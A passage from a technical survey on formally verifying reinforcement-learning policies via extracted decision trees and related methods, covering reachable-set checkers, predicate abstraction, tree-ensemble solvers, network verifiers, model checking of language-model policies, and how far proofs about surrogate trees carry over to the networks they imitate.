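VESPA, the system by König and colleagues, contains the most recent verifier of this kind. Its specification for cart-pole includes both the pole's angle and the cart's position, and its trees have up to seven levels of tests. After every step, the verifier drops exact duplicates and any box that lies inside another box produced by the same action. Containment alone would be enough for a correct verdict, but the actions must also match because each box stores a record of its past actions, which VESPA uses to trace a violation back to its origin. Dropping these boxes adds no error, since the verifier never merges two boxes into a larger one. It also rounds every bound outwards so that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can't invalidate a proof.

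The verifier proved the original trees safe for an average of 63.8 steps, and for at least 92.7 after VESPA retrained them on the violations it found. The 63.8 average excludes 13 training runs in which the verifier ran out of memory before reporting a violation. Bastani and colleagues had proved safety for 10 steps, and König and colleagues describe their own proofs as reaching about nine times further than earlier ones. That holds for the full specification, but Schilling and colleagues had already proved a much smaller tree safe indefinitely when checking only the pole's angle.

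No tree passed for all 200 steps. Of the 48 retraining runs, 40 ended because the list of boxes no longer fitted in the memory of a data-centre graphics processor. König and colleagues therefore attribute the lack of a complete proof to memory limits rather than to the quality of the policies.

Over-approximation adds to the problem, even though the error in a single step is tiny. In a sample of 18,581 boxes, the median excess was at most 0.02 per cent of the true width in every dimension. But if a box extends slightly too far across a threshold, the verifier splits off a sliver and moves it with the wrong action, and the sliver then produces a separate family of boxes. A proof that covers more steps may contain more of these families.

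This effect can produce false alarms. For 18 cart-pole trees, König and colleagues took the part of the start box that led to the first reported violation, divided it into 16 smaller boxes, and checked each one. In 16 of 21 cases, every small box was safe beyond the step at which the original check had reported the violation. Those alarms were false at that step, though the trees may still fail later. On the mountain-car task, by contrast, at least one simulated episode failed in 98.6 per cent of the start regions that the verifier could not prove safe. Because the reliability of an "unsafe" verdict depends on the task, an engineer should look for a concrete failing episode before acting on one.

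### Grouping states to remove the horizon

*Predicate abstraction* avoids the growing list of pieces by fixing the groups of states in advance. The engineer or the checker chooses true-or-false statements about the state, called predicates, and groups together all states for which the same predicates are true. With p predicates there are at most 2ᵖ groups, however long the system runs. The checker draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy takes at least one state in the first to a state in the second. If no chain of arrows leads from a start group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for any number of steps.

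In the example tree, suppose that the system starts with x at most 3 and v at most 1, and that a state is unsafe if x exceeds 10. The first three predicates are "x is at most 3", "v is at most 1" and "x is at most 10". An arrow goes from the start group to the group with x between 3 and 10 and v at most 1, because the state (2.5, 0.9) moves to (3.4, −0.1). Another arrow goes from that group to an unsafe one, because (9.5, 1) moves to (10.5, 0). Together, the arrows form a path from the start group to an unsafe group.

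The chain is *spurious* because its two arrows come from different states. A system that starts with v at most 1 has a velocity of at most 0 after one step. The tree then keeps outputting "left", so x never increases again and never exceeds 4. Adding the predicate "v is at most 0" separates the states that the system reaches from those that could become unsafe. This removes the chain and proves that the policy is safe forever. Checkers can automatically test whether a chain corresponds to a real trajectory and, if it doesn't, add a predicate that removes it. They repeat this until they find either a proof or a real failure.

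For each possible arrow, a solver checks whether the first group contains a state in which the policy chooses a given action and that action leads into the second group. The groups and arrows work the same way for any kind of policy, provided that some solver can do this check. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) takes a method designed for neural networks and replaces the solver with one for tree ensembles.

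### Why many trees are harder than one

In a tree ensemble, each tree gives every action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that in some state the first of three trees gives two actions the scores 6 and 1, the second gives them 5 and 8, and the third gives them 1 and 5. The totals are 12 and 14, so the policy takes the second action even though the first tree scores it much lower. Because the action depends on all the trees, the checker has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and 20 trees with up to 256 leaves each allow up to about 10⁴⁸ combinations. Most are impossible because the leaf regions don't overlap, but the checker still has to rule them out. Each additional tree can multiply the number of cases, much like each additional unit in a ReLU network.

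Checkers save work by stopping as soon as they can settle a property. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes one such tool, VoTE, which first computes rough bounds on the scores over the whole input region. If these bounds don't settle the property, VoTE splits the region along the leaves of one tree, computes tighter bounds for each part, and continues with the remaining trees where necessary. It examines one branch of this search at a time, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained ensembles to imitate the aircraft networks from the Reluplex study and used VoTE to check them against the same ten properties, all of which concern single decisions.

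Jain and colleagues used Veritas, a solver introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020). To find an input on which a chosen action scores highest, Veritas narrows a box of inputs until it overlaps only one leaf of each tree. The version they used accepts only conditions that each restrict a single variable, but a query about movement has to include equations such as x′ = x + v. Jain and colleagues therefore added trees to the ensemble that subtract a large penalty from the chosen action's score whenever an equation does not hold, so the action can score highest only on inputs that satisfy every equation. The number of added trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in an equation, which is acceptable only because most equations contain few variables.

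On all but the smallest problems, Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 and a general optimisation program. Jain and colleagues also compared the ensembles with the networks they imitated, on puzzles with blocks, two transport tasks and a simulated robot. The ensembles usually agreed with the networks on nearly every state and earned similar rewards. They were almost always faster to verify, often by orders of magnitude. In some cases, verifying an ensemble took seconds, while verifying its network was unfinished after 12 hours. Wherever the checks gave an answer on the puzzles and transport tasks, the best ensemble was safe if its network was. The researchers had already discarded every policy that failed in simulation, which weakens this evidence.

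The robot example shows that proving an ensemble safe does not prove that the network it imitates is safe. Jain and colleagues trained ensembles to imitate a network that they knew could drive the robot into a wall. The ensembles were safe because they turned in the last step before the wall instead of driving on. The researchers call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the difference. If an engineer had used such an ensemble as a surrogate, the safety proof would have been correct for the ensemble, but the network could still have driven the robot into the wall.

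More recent work also follows reachable sets, but without over-approximation. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller (2026) consider tasks in which every variable is a whole number within fixed limits. They write each state as a string of bits and store sets of states as *binary decision diagrams*, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests on the bits. Identical parts of a diagram are stored only once, so a small diagram can represent a very large set exactly. The search begins with all the initial states and repeatedly computes successors until it finds an unsafe state or finds no new states.

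The difficult part is working out in which states the ensemble chooses each action. One method goes through the trees in turn and stops as soon as no other action can overtake the leading one. If the leading action is ahead by 13 points and the remaining trees could reduce the gap by at most 12, the method doesn't need to check their leaves. Another method represents the trees' scores as diagrams and adds them up, and it works best when limited to the states that the search has just reached.

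With that refinement, a policy of 20 trees for a six-block puzzle took 138 seconds to verify, compared with 3,153 seconds for the method by Jain and colleagues. Another policy took 12 seconds instead of 2,118. The refined method settled only one more policy than theirs, 27 out of 30 compared with 26. Schubert and Höller's other variants settled two more, and the last remains unsettled beyond 28 steps. The method requires finitely many states, so applying it to cart-pole would mean rounding the state to a grid. A proof about the real system would then have to account for the rounding.

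## Tree size, fidelity and the cost of checking

A larger tree can follow its network more closely, but the checker then has more cases to go through. This trade-off involves four quantities: fidelity, return, size (the number of nodes or leaves) and checking time (how long a solver takes on a particular specification). Any of them can change while the others stay the same.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes a policy that became far more accurate but stopped meeting its safety requirement after a round of corrections. The policy drives a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. The taxi has to finish two jobs and, until then, must never carry a passenger while it has fewer than 4 units of fuel. Before the corrections, the policy chose an optimal action in 37.9 per cent of the states and met the requirement with probability 1. Afterwards,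 it chose an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of the states and met the requirement with probability 0. The percentages count every state in the model, including those the taxi never enters, so a few wrong actions on its route were enough to violate the requirement. A language model wrote this policy as a small neural network, rather than extracting it from an oracle, but the percentage of optimal actions is similar to fidelity to a perfect oracle.

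Tree size is also only a rough guide to checking time. König and colleagues' cart-pole trees have at most 128 leaves, but most of the 200-step proofs for them ran out of memory. Checking a single decision takes seconds, even on a tree several times as large.

### What a slanted boundary costs

Suppose that x and y both lie between 0 and 1, and that the oracle takes one action where y is above x and another where it is below. A tree that tests one variable at a time has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. It can cut the square into k columns, each 1/k wide, and give every column a single threshold on y, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the column. That takes 2k leaves. In each column, the tree is wrong on two small triangles whose short sides are 1/(2k) long, so the total error is

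$$k \cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{2k}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4k}.$$

Suppose a policy's decision boundary is the diagonal of a square, and a tree with axis-aligned splits approximates it by dividing the square into equal columns and splitting each column once. Getting the action wrong on only 1 per cent of the square's area takes 25 columns, and so 50 leaves. Reducing the error to 0.1 per cent takes 500 leaves. A tree that allows diagonal splits can represent the same boundary exactly, with one split and two leaves.

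No arrangement of L boxes has a lower error than the columns. If the diagonal runs through a leaf's box over a stretch of width w, the box contains an area of at least w²/2 on each side of the line. The leaf assigns one action to the whole box, so it is wrong on one side and adds at least w²/2 to the error. The widths add up to 1, so the total error is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then 1/(2L), the same as for the columns. A greedy algorithm such as CART may need more leaves to reach the same error.

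The number of leaves grows quickly with the number of variables. For three variables and a boundary where the third equals the average of the other two, the columns become k² pillars with two leaves each, and the error is 1/(6k). An error of 1 per cent takes 17 × 17 pillars, or 578 leaves. With four variables, as in cart-pole, the same construction takes 5,488 leaves for the same error. For d variables it needs 2k^(d−1) leaves, so cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the number of leaves by 10^(d−1). But a boundary that depends on only two of the variables needs no more leaves than the boundary in the square, which is one reason trees for larger problems can stay manageable.

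Return often depends much less on tree size than fidelity does. If the oracle takes the action with the higher Q-value and Q changes smoothly, the two actions have the same value on the boundary and nearly the same value next to it. If a wrong action loses |y − x|, the average loss over the square is 1/(24k²), or 1/15,000 with k = 25 columns. Going from 50 leaves to 500 raises fidelity from 99 to 99.9 per cent but barely increases return.

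The argument fails where the two actions have very different consequences, for example where one clears the corner of an obstacle and the other hits it. The states in the thin triangles along the boundary are then critical, and a safety proof has to cover them however small the triangles are. The staircase also makes the proof harder, because the checker may have to cut a set of reachable states at the edges of each step. A slanted split avoids these edges, but it produces slanted pieces that the checker can't describe exactly as boxes.

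### How far VIPER's trees fall short of the best ones

On the harder half-cheetah task, VIPER's tree earned 96 per cent of the network's return but had 9,757 nodes, 4,879 of them leaves. The reported results cover return and size but not fidelity or checking time, so they don't show that such a tree can be verified over many steps. They also don't show that the tree had to be so large.

To find out how much of a tree's size or poor performance comes from the copying, one has to know the best tree of the same size. Vos and Verwer computed it for small tasks with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For every state s and action a, the unknown x(s, a) measures how often the agent takes a in s, with later steps counting for less. The solver maximises

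$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s',a,s)\,x(s',a) = p_0(s) \;\text{ for every } s,$$

where R(s, a) is the expected reward, p₀ gives the start probabilities, and γ is the discount per step (0.99 in their experiments). The condition says that the agent must leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives there. Other unknowns, each either 0 or 1, select one test for every node and one action for every leaf, and x(s, a) has to be zero unless the tree takes action a in s.

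A state that the tree's own policy never reaches has x(s, a) = 0 for every action, so it adds nothing to the total. Using a leaf on such a state therefore does not improve the total that the solver optimizes, whereas VIPER used a leaf this way on the ice grid.

On seven of the 13 tasks, the solver also proved that no tree with three levels of tests could do better. On the same scale as before, from 0 (random) to 1 (optimal), the averages over three runs were:

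| Task | States | VIPER | Best three-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a three-dimensional grid | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordering stock for a shop | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic lights at a junction | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Slippery ice, 8 by 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Slippery ice, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Artificial task against greedy splitting | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

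VIPER found a tree as good as the solver's on three tasks and nearly as good on a fourth. Its shortfall on the last task is due to CART's greedy splitting at least as much as to imitation. On the other six tasks the best tree is unknown, so VIPER may fall further short of it than the solver's score suggests. The worst known case is a task in which a tiger chases an antelope, where VIPER's tree scored −0.10, slightly worse than random, and the solver's scored 0.52.

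Vos and Verwer also ran dtcontrol, a tool that grows a tree until it reproduces a given policy in every state, so the tree's fidelity is always 100 per cent. For the robot in the three-dimensional grid, the exact copy has 68 tests, while a tree with seven tests earns the same return. The extra tests reproduce choices that don't affect the return. The difference in size would hardly affect a checker, but it would make the whole policy harder for a person to follow.

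Optimal trees are useful for judging extracted trees, but they can't yet replace extraction. The solver took two seconds on the 4-by-4 ice grid and about 98 seconds on the 8-by-8 grid, but after two hours it had not proved its tree optimal on the 12-by-12 grid. For noughts and crosses, which has 2,424 states, the optimization problem has more than 218,000 constraints. Cart-pole has infinitely many states, so it can't be written in this form unless its states are first rounded to a grid.

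### Pruning, and what an average return can hide

If an extracted tree is larger than it needs to be, an engineer can also cut it down afterwards. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* compares three ways of doing this. The one that worked best on most tasks counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones in a batch, and runs the smaller tree to see whether it still earns enough. If it doesn't, the method splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. After a round that ended with a return of R_{i−1}, the next tree must earn at least

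$$R_{\min,i} = \min\big(\max(R_{i-1}-\Delta,\;\Phi),\;R_{\text{base}}-\Delta\big),$$

where R_base is the original return, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one round, and Φ is the lowest return acceptable overall. With values of 500, 10 and 450, the first pruned tree must earn 490. If it only just passes, the second must earn 480, and the limit can keep falling until it reaches 450.

On cart-pole, this reduced the tree to six leaves without hurting its performance. The results for lunar landing with continuous thrust were less orderly:

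| Leaves | Average return | Spread between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 117 | 149.0 | 162.1 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |

The tree with 32 leaves does better on average than the one with 117, and its results vary much less. A tree could still meet a limit on the average if only the spread of its results increased.

The study describes its acceptance rule as a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version is worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. Such a test can easily miss a safety problem. Suppose one leaf keeps the pole from falling in one episode out of 10,000, and without it that episode earns 0 instead of 500. Removing the leaf lowers the average return by 0.05, far less than a margin of 10, and a benchmark of 100 episodes would probably never visit the leaf. The method adds to the risk by starting with the branches that the policy rarely uses,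 which include emergency branches. The study measures return after each cut because some rarely visited nodes are crucial for a high return, but this protects a branch only if removing it noticeably lowers the measured average.

Other rarely visited leaves are useless, like those VIPER placed on the far side of the ice grid. An engineer can tell the two kinds apart using a checker's reachable sets, but not using visit counts. If none of the reachable sets overlaps a leaf's region within the horizon, changing the action there can't affect the proof. The study also merges neighbouring leaves with the same action, which is always safe because it changes no decisions. After any other cut, the engineer has to run the checker again.

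### Verifying the network directly

Extracting a tree for checking makes sense only if the network itself is too hard to check. In 2018 it often was, but verification tools have improved a great deal since then.

Most modern verifiers compute bounds instead of following every combination of active and inactive units. For example, if a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between 0 and ¾(z + 1), the straight line that joins the outputs at the two ends. Passing such linear bounds through all the layers gives bounds on the network's outputs, which may be enough to decide whether the property holds. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the problem, for example into one case where a unit is active and one where it is inactive, and computes tighter bounds for each. The tool α,β-CROWN does this for many cases at once on a graphics processor. It won the field's annual competition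 in 2025, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

The competition used 25 sets of problems, and the largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. One set consists of the aircraft networks from the Reluplex study. That study's checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds per check so that all 186 checks fit into six hours, though this limit doesn't show how many a given tool solves. The 2018 comparison between VIPER's Pong tree and Reluplex is therefore weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

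Competition problems for networks now include even stability. One of the 2025 problem sets requires a Lyapunov proof for a network that controls a simulated quadrotor. It replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a second small network trained to approximate them, so a proof covers the approximation and not the quadrotor.

The parameter counts are also hard to compare, because the questions cover different shares of the possible inputs. Those about the 138-million-parameter classifier start with changes to a single pixel, a tiny part of the space of possible images. A question about a cart-pole involves only four numbers but can cover every start state. More importantly, most of the competition's questions are about what a network outputs for one set of inputs, whereas the hard questions about a policy are about what happens after many decisions.

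*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition on networks that control a moving system, with four tools and 12 benchmark problems. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration, and the tools have to show that the car doesn't get too close to a braking car ahead during the next 5 seconds, or 50 decisions. In another, a network with 500 units has to steer a simple vehicle to a target within 50 decisions, from a small start box at most 0.05 wide in any direction. Sasaki and colleagues write that very large networks are still out of reach and that reasoning about networks that control physical systems remains a key challenge. One of the four tools assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of once per period, so it analyses a slightly different system.

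Networks that choose their actions at random need a different method. A policy-gradient network might push left 70 per cent of the time, whereas an extracted tree usually has one fixed action per leaf, so a proof about the tree concerns a different kind of policy. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group similar states together and compute the lowest and highest probability of each action within a group. If pushing right leads to failure and its probability in the group lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the probability of failure in that step is at most 0.4. Carrying these intervals forward gives an upper limit on the probability that the network fails within a fixed number of steps. If a group is too broad, its intervals are too wide to give a useful limit, so the method keeps splitting groups where the uncertainty is greatest.

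The best argument for direct verification is that the proof covers the policy that actually runs, so the engineer gives up no return and doesn't need to show that a tree agrees with the network in every critical state. Network verifiers are complicated programs, however, and their errors are a serious enough concern that the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One set of competition problems contains only false properties with hard-to-find counterexamples, so a tool that claims to prove one of them probably has a bug. Checking the toy Pong tree, by contrast, took fewer than 300 lines of code on top of Z3.

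Trees were also faster to verify than networks in Schilling and colleagues' quadrotor test and in nearly all of Jain and colleagues' comparisons, but both studies predate current network verifiers. Rerunning the same tasks with 2026 tools would show whether trees are still faster.

### Querying the network in every state

If a task has finitely many states, a simpler way to verify a network is to compute its action in every state it can reach. COOL-MC, a tool published in 2022, starts from the initial state, runs the network once to get its action, and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The result is a Markov chain, a list of states with the probabilities of moving between them. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the chain ever reaches, for example, a state where the fuel tank is empty.

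The number of cases depends only on the task, not on the network's internal structure, though a deeper network takes a little longer to run in each state. The answer applies to the network itself, has no step limit, and accounts for chance in the environment. On the 4-by-4 ice grid, for example, a network trained by reinforcement learning falls into the water with a probability of 0.18. Storm calculates that even the best possible policy reaches the goal with a probability of only 0.822, so the network can't do noticeably better.

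The number of states limits a checker that handles them one at a time. The largest model in Gross's experiments has 16,496 states, and its networks have two layers of 32 units. Rounding each of cart-pole's four variables to one of 1,000 values would give up to 10¹² states, and the result would still apply only to the rounded system. With a tree, a checker can instead use the leaf regions to move infinitely many states at once.

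| Approach | Policy that the proof covers | Scale of the published examples | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following reachable sets of a tree | The tree | Up to 128 leaves (cart-pole) | About 93 on average |
| Network verifiers | The network | Up to 138 million parameters | Usually one decision |
| Closed-loop network tools | The network | Up to 500 units (vehicle steering) | 50 decisions |
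| Querying every reachable state | Any policy | 16,496 states | No limit |

The rows describe different tasks, and the rows for the network tools list what the competitions required, not what every tool achieved. The case for extraction is strongest when the states are continuous, the actions are few and the requirement covers many steps. For a small task with finitely many states, extracting a tree seems to offer little benefit for a proof.

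Even an exact result applies only to the task that was modelled. Gross took six networks that completed two taxi jobs with probability 1 and checked them on a version with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The first check could not have revealed this difference because it stopped at the end of the second job.

### Language models and the limits of scale

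The same method works for a language model, since the checker needs only an action for each state. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turn every state into a prompt that describes the task and requests one action, and a short program extracts the action from the reply. They fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. They test five open models with at most about 7 billion parameters.

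On the ice grid, four of the five models fell into the water with a probability of 0.96 or more. The fifth never fell, but it visited only four squares, so it can't have reached the goal, which is six moves from the start. It would still satisfy a specification whose only requirement is "never fall into the water".

The language models were also slow. One model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for 17 states, while Gross and colleagues list the time for the reinforcement-learning network as 0 seconds. On a stock-trading task, the same model had not finished after five hours. These models are small by the standards of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But for a model of any size, the verdict holds only for one wording of the prompt, one way of reading the reply and one seed. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language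 Model Outputs* (2025) applies probabilistic model checking to the text that a language model generates instead of to its choice of actions.

Neither approach extracts a program. Extracting one would be easy on a task with finitely many states, because the checker ends up with a complete list of states and actions, which a tool such as dtcontrol can turn into a tree with perfect fidelity. But by then the checker has already verified the list, so the tree would help only a human reader.

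No one appears to have published a program extracted from a whole language model that a checker can verify. Extraction has so far dealt with much smaller policies. Besides the half-cheetah tree, the larger examples include DAGGER's tree for Pong and the multi-agent trees with about 1,800 leaves per agent. Their networks may take images as input, but the trees take a short list of named quantities, and nobody has such a list for everything a prompt can contain. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens. It is also unclear what specification a checker would use for most of what a language model does.

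Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless proposed something of this kind in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which Gross and colleagues cite. In their plan, AI tools would work out the algorithms that a network has learned and rewrite them as code with a proof of correctness. They argue that a proof is the only assurance that holds against a system more capable than the people testing it. A sceptic can reply that what a language model has learned may not reduce to any program short enough to verify, since the tree for one simulated runner already needed nearly 5,000 leaves.

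Gross's taxi policies come from a more modest approach, in which the language model writes a small policy and the model checker verifies it. Two recent language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote networks for the ice grid, the taxi and the stock market. In all 18 runs, the network reached the best probability that any policy can achieve. Many replies were unusable, often because a table of weights had a row too many or too few, but a simple check caught these before verification began. The proof covers only the small network, so nobody needs to understand the language model that wrote it.

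## Whether safe behaviour survives the copying

A tree that replaces a network has to reproduce the behaviour that kept the system safe. VIPER returns the tree that scores best in validation. In cart-pole, a high score should be a good indicator of safety, because every unsafe episode ends early, which reduces the return. König and colleagues checked whether cart-pole trees with near-maximal returns are actually safe.

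### An audit of trees with near-maximal returns

They extracted 21 trees with VIPER, three for each of seven size limits between 2 and 128 leaves. The oracle was a deep Q-network, which is trained to estimate Q. They also trained 32 policies with SYMPOL, which trains trees directly on reward instead of copying a network. From each group they picked three policies that averaged at least 490 out of 500 over 30 episodes, and ran their verifier on all six.

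The verifier proved all six safe for 10 steps, the horizon of Bastani and colleagues' proof, but none for 200. An "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm, so König and colleagues also ran the VIPER trees from 100 million random start states. Two of the three high-return trees failed before step 200 from at least one of these starts. One of the two, a tree with ten levels of tests, failed from only 12 of the 100 million.

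A batch of 1,000 test episodes would contain such a failure with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 1.2\times 10^{-7})^{1000} \approx 0.0001.$$

If a tree fails in about one episode in 8.3 million, an engineer would have to run about 25 million episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. The failures lower the average return by at most 0.00006, which is too little to show up in a validation score. Giving critical states extra weight doesn't help either if the dataset contains no states from the region where the tree goes wrong. With four variables, a box whose sides are just under 2 per cent as long as those of the start box fills only about one part in 8.3 million of its volume, because the fractions multiply.

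The verifier proved none of the 21 VIPER trees safe, and 20 of them failed from at least one sampled start. The exception appears to be the third high-return tree, which had no failures in 100 million starts. This puts its failure rate below 3 in 100 million with 95 per cent confidence, but doesn't prove the tree safe.

The audit doesn't show whether copying caused the failures, because König and colleagues did not audit the original network. Running the network from the same 12 starts would answer the question in seconds. If it also drops the pole, the tree copied a flaw; otherwise, the copying introduced one. Both have happened in earlier cases. The toy Pong tree missed a ball that its network returned, while the unstable cart-pole tree inherited its network's fault.

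These trees are also new. The 2018 cart-pole tree came from a different kind of oracle on a variant of the task, and nobody seems to have tested it this thoroughly. The SYMPOL policies, which had no network to copy, also failed to get a 200-step safety proof. König and colleagues report concrete failures only for the VIPER trees, so some of the SYMPOL verdicts may be false alarms. Still, policies that weren't copied from a network can clearly also have a high return without a safety proof.

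Some evidence from language models suggests that safety carries over better when the copy learns from its own mistakes, as in DAGGER. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a small teacher model whose creators had built safety into its pretraining data. The student model wrote its own responses, and the teacher corrected them word by word. They report that this method worked better than training the student on responses written by the teacher. Later training on maths problems raised the success rate of attacks on this student by 5 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model with conventional safety training. But these success rates are averages over sets of attacks, so they would not reveal a failure as rare as that of the ten-level tree.

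### How far a proof about the tree carries over

A surrogate tree leaves the network in control, so an engineer needs a way to get from the tree's failure probability to the network's. Imagine running both policies from the same start state, with the same random events in the environment. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states. If the network's episode contains a failure, then either the tree's episode contains the same failure or the two policies disagreed at some earlier point. Therefore

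$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + q,$$

where q is the probability that an episode contains at least one disagreement. The probability of a disagreement somewhere in H steps is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step. If ε is the average of these over the episode, then q is at most Hε, and

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon.$$

Farooq and Iqbal state this bound in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, the multi-drone study with the large trees discussed earlier. The bound resembles the one for behavioural cloning but has only one factor of the horizon, because a failure counts once per episode rather than again at every later step.

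The bound holds only if ε is measured on states from complete episodes that begin from the intended start distribution and run under one of the two policies. Either policy works because both reach the state where they first disagree. VIPER's aggregated dataset is unsuitable because it also contains states from early, discarded trees. States spread evenly over the state space are unsuitable too. If the system later starts from different states, the engineer has to measure ε again.

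The multi-drone study has episodes of 200 steps and a fidelity of 97.9 per cent, so ε is 0.021 and the added term is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. It is even looser for a team, because a disagreement by any one of the five drones can make the two runs diverge. If 0.021 is each drone's error rate, the added term becomes 21.

To keep the added term down to 1 per cent over 200 steps, ε must be at most 0.01/200, or 0.00005, which is a fidelity of 99.995 per cent. Measuring such a high fidelity takes a lot of data. If the true error rate were above 0.00005, the chance of drawing n independent states without a single disagreement would be less than

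$$(1 - 0.00005)^n,$$

which falls to 5 per cent at about n = 60,000. States from the same episode are not independent, so 60,000 consecutive states are weaker evidence than this suggests.

It is easier to estimate q directly by counting whole episodes. If the two policies agree throughout 300 independent episodes, then q is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But an engineer could instead run the network for 300 episodes, without a tree, and look for failures. If there are none, the network's failure probability is below 1 per cent with the same confidence. This second test is also easier to pass, because the network can disagree with the tree without failing.

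If engineers use only sampling to establish that the tree agrees with the network, a proof about the tree adds nothing to the guarantee for the network. They have to prove the agreement too for the proof to apply to the network. The tree can still be useful for finding faults, because every counterexample in it is a start state worth trying on the network.

### The multi-drone study

Farooq and Iqbal went further than anyone else in testing a surrogate's results against the networks it imitates. Their drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays still or moves one cell, and it sends one of 128 message codes to any drones within 8 cells. Teams of three, five and seven drones learned the task by reinforcement learning, and most of the results concern the team of five.

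The trees come from plain CART, without DAGGER's loop or VIPER's weights. Most of the gain from the hand-designed features came from distances and angles to targets, neighbours and boundaries, which raised fidelity by 11.2 percentage points. Features of the messages, such as how many neighbours sent the same code, added 5.3 points, and features of the task, such as the time remaining, added 3.2. Fidelity also rose with tree depth, from 91.2 per cent with 10 levels of tests to 97.9 with 15. With 20 levels it was only slightly higher, at 98.3, although the trees had more than twice as many leaves and the whole process took 71 per cent longer.

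A program then translates each tree into the input language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Like Storm, PRISM takes a Markov chain and computes the probability of an event. The requirements are formulas such as

$$P_{\le 0.01}[\Diamond\, \text{collision}],$$

which means that the probability of a collision at any point in the episode is at most 1 per cent. PRISM needs finitely many states, so every test in the tree has to become a test on whole numbers. On a grid, for example, "the distance is at most 3.5" is equivalent to "the squared distance is at most 12".

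The Markov chain doesn't follow the trees exactly. Each leaf has a *purity*, the share of held-out examples in that leaf on which the network takes the leaf's action. In the model, the drone takes that action with a probability equal to the purity and otherwise picks another action at random. This is meant to allow for the network's disagreements with the tree, but those disagreements depend on the state rather than on chance, so strictly speaking PRISM verifies a third policy that differs from both the tree and the network.

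Five drones have too many joint states to check together, so PRISM checks two at a time, while a statistical model fitted to 1,000 recorded episodes represents the others. The probability of any collision is at most the sum of the collision probabilities for all the pairs. Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. The whole process took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

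The five-drone model met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six of the results. The table shows these six, the other two safety requirements and the second requirement that failed:

| Requirement | Limit | Model from trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
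| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones get stuck | at most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| Team always stays connected | at least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| Team captures a target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Team captures all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
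| Drones take on different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% | – |

For the three simulated safety requirements, the model and the networks differ by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points. The study says these differences lie within its 95 per cent confidence intervals, but each is larger than the reported margin (0.09, 0.26 and 0.29 points respectively). The differences are small but probably real. The networks did better than the model in all six comparisons, which is reassuring, but the method does not guarantee it.

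About 68 per cent of the disagreements between tree and network occur when a drone has at least three others in communication range, and only 7 per cent when another drone is within 2 cells. Farooq and Iqbal use this to explain why the safety results carry over better than the others. But 7 per cent of 0.021 over 200 steps is still 0.29 disagreements per drone, or about 1.5 per episode for a team of five. If every one of these could cause a collision, the bound would still be too loose to be useful. The networks collide in only 0.2 per cent of episodes, so nearly all of these disagreements must be harmless, but fidelity alone can't show which ones are harmful.

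### Where the drone study's error estimate fails

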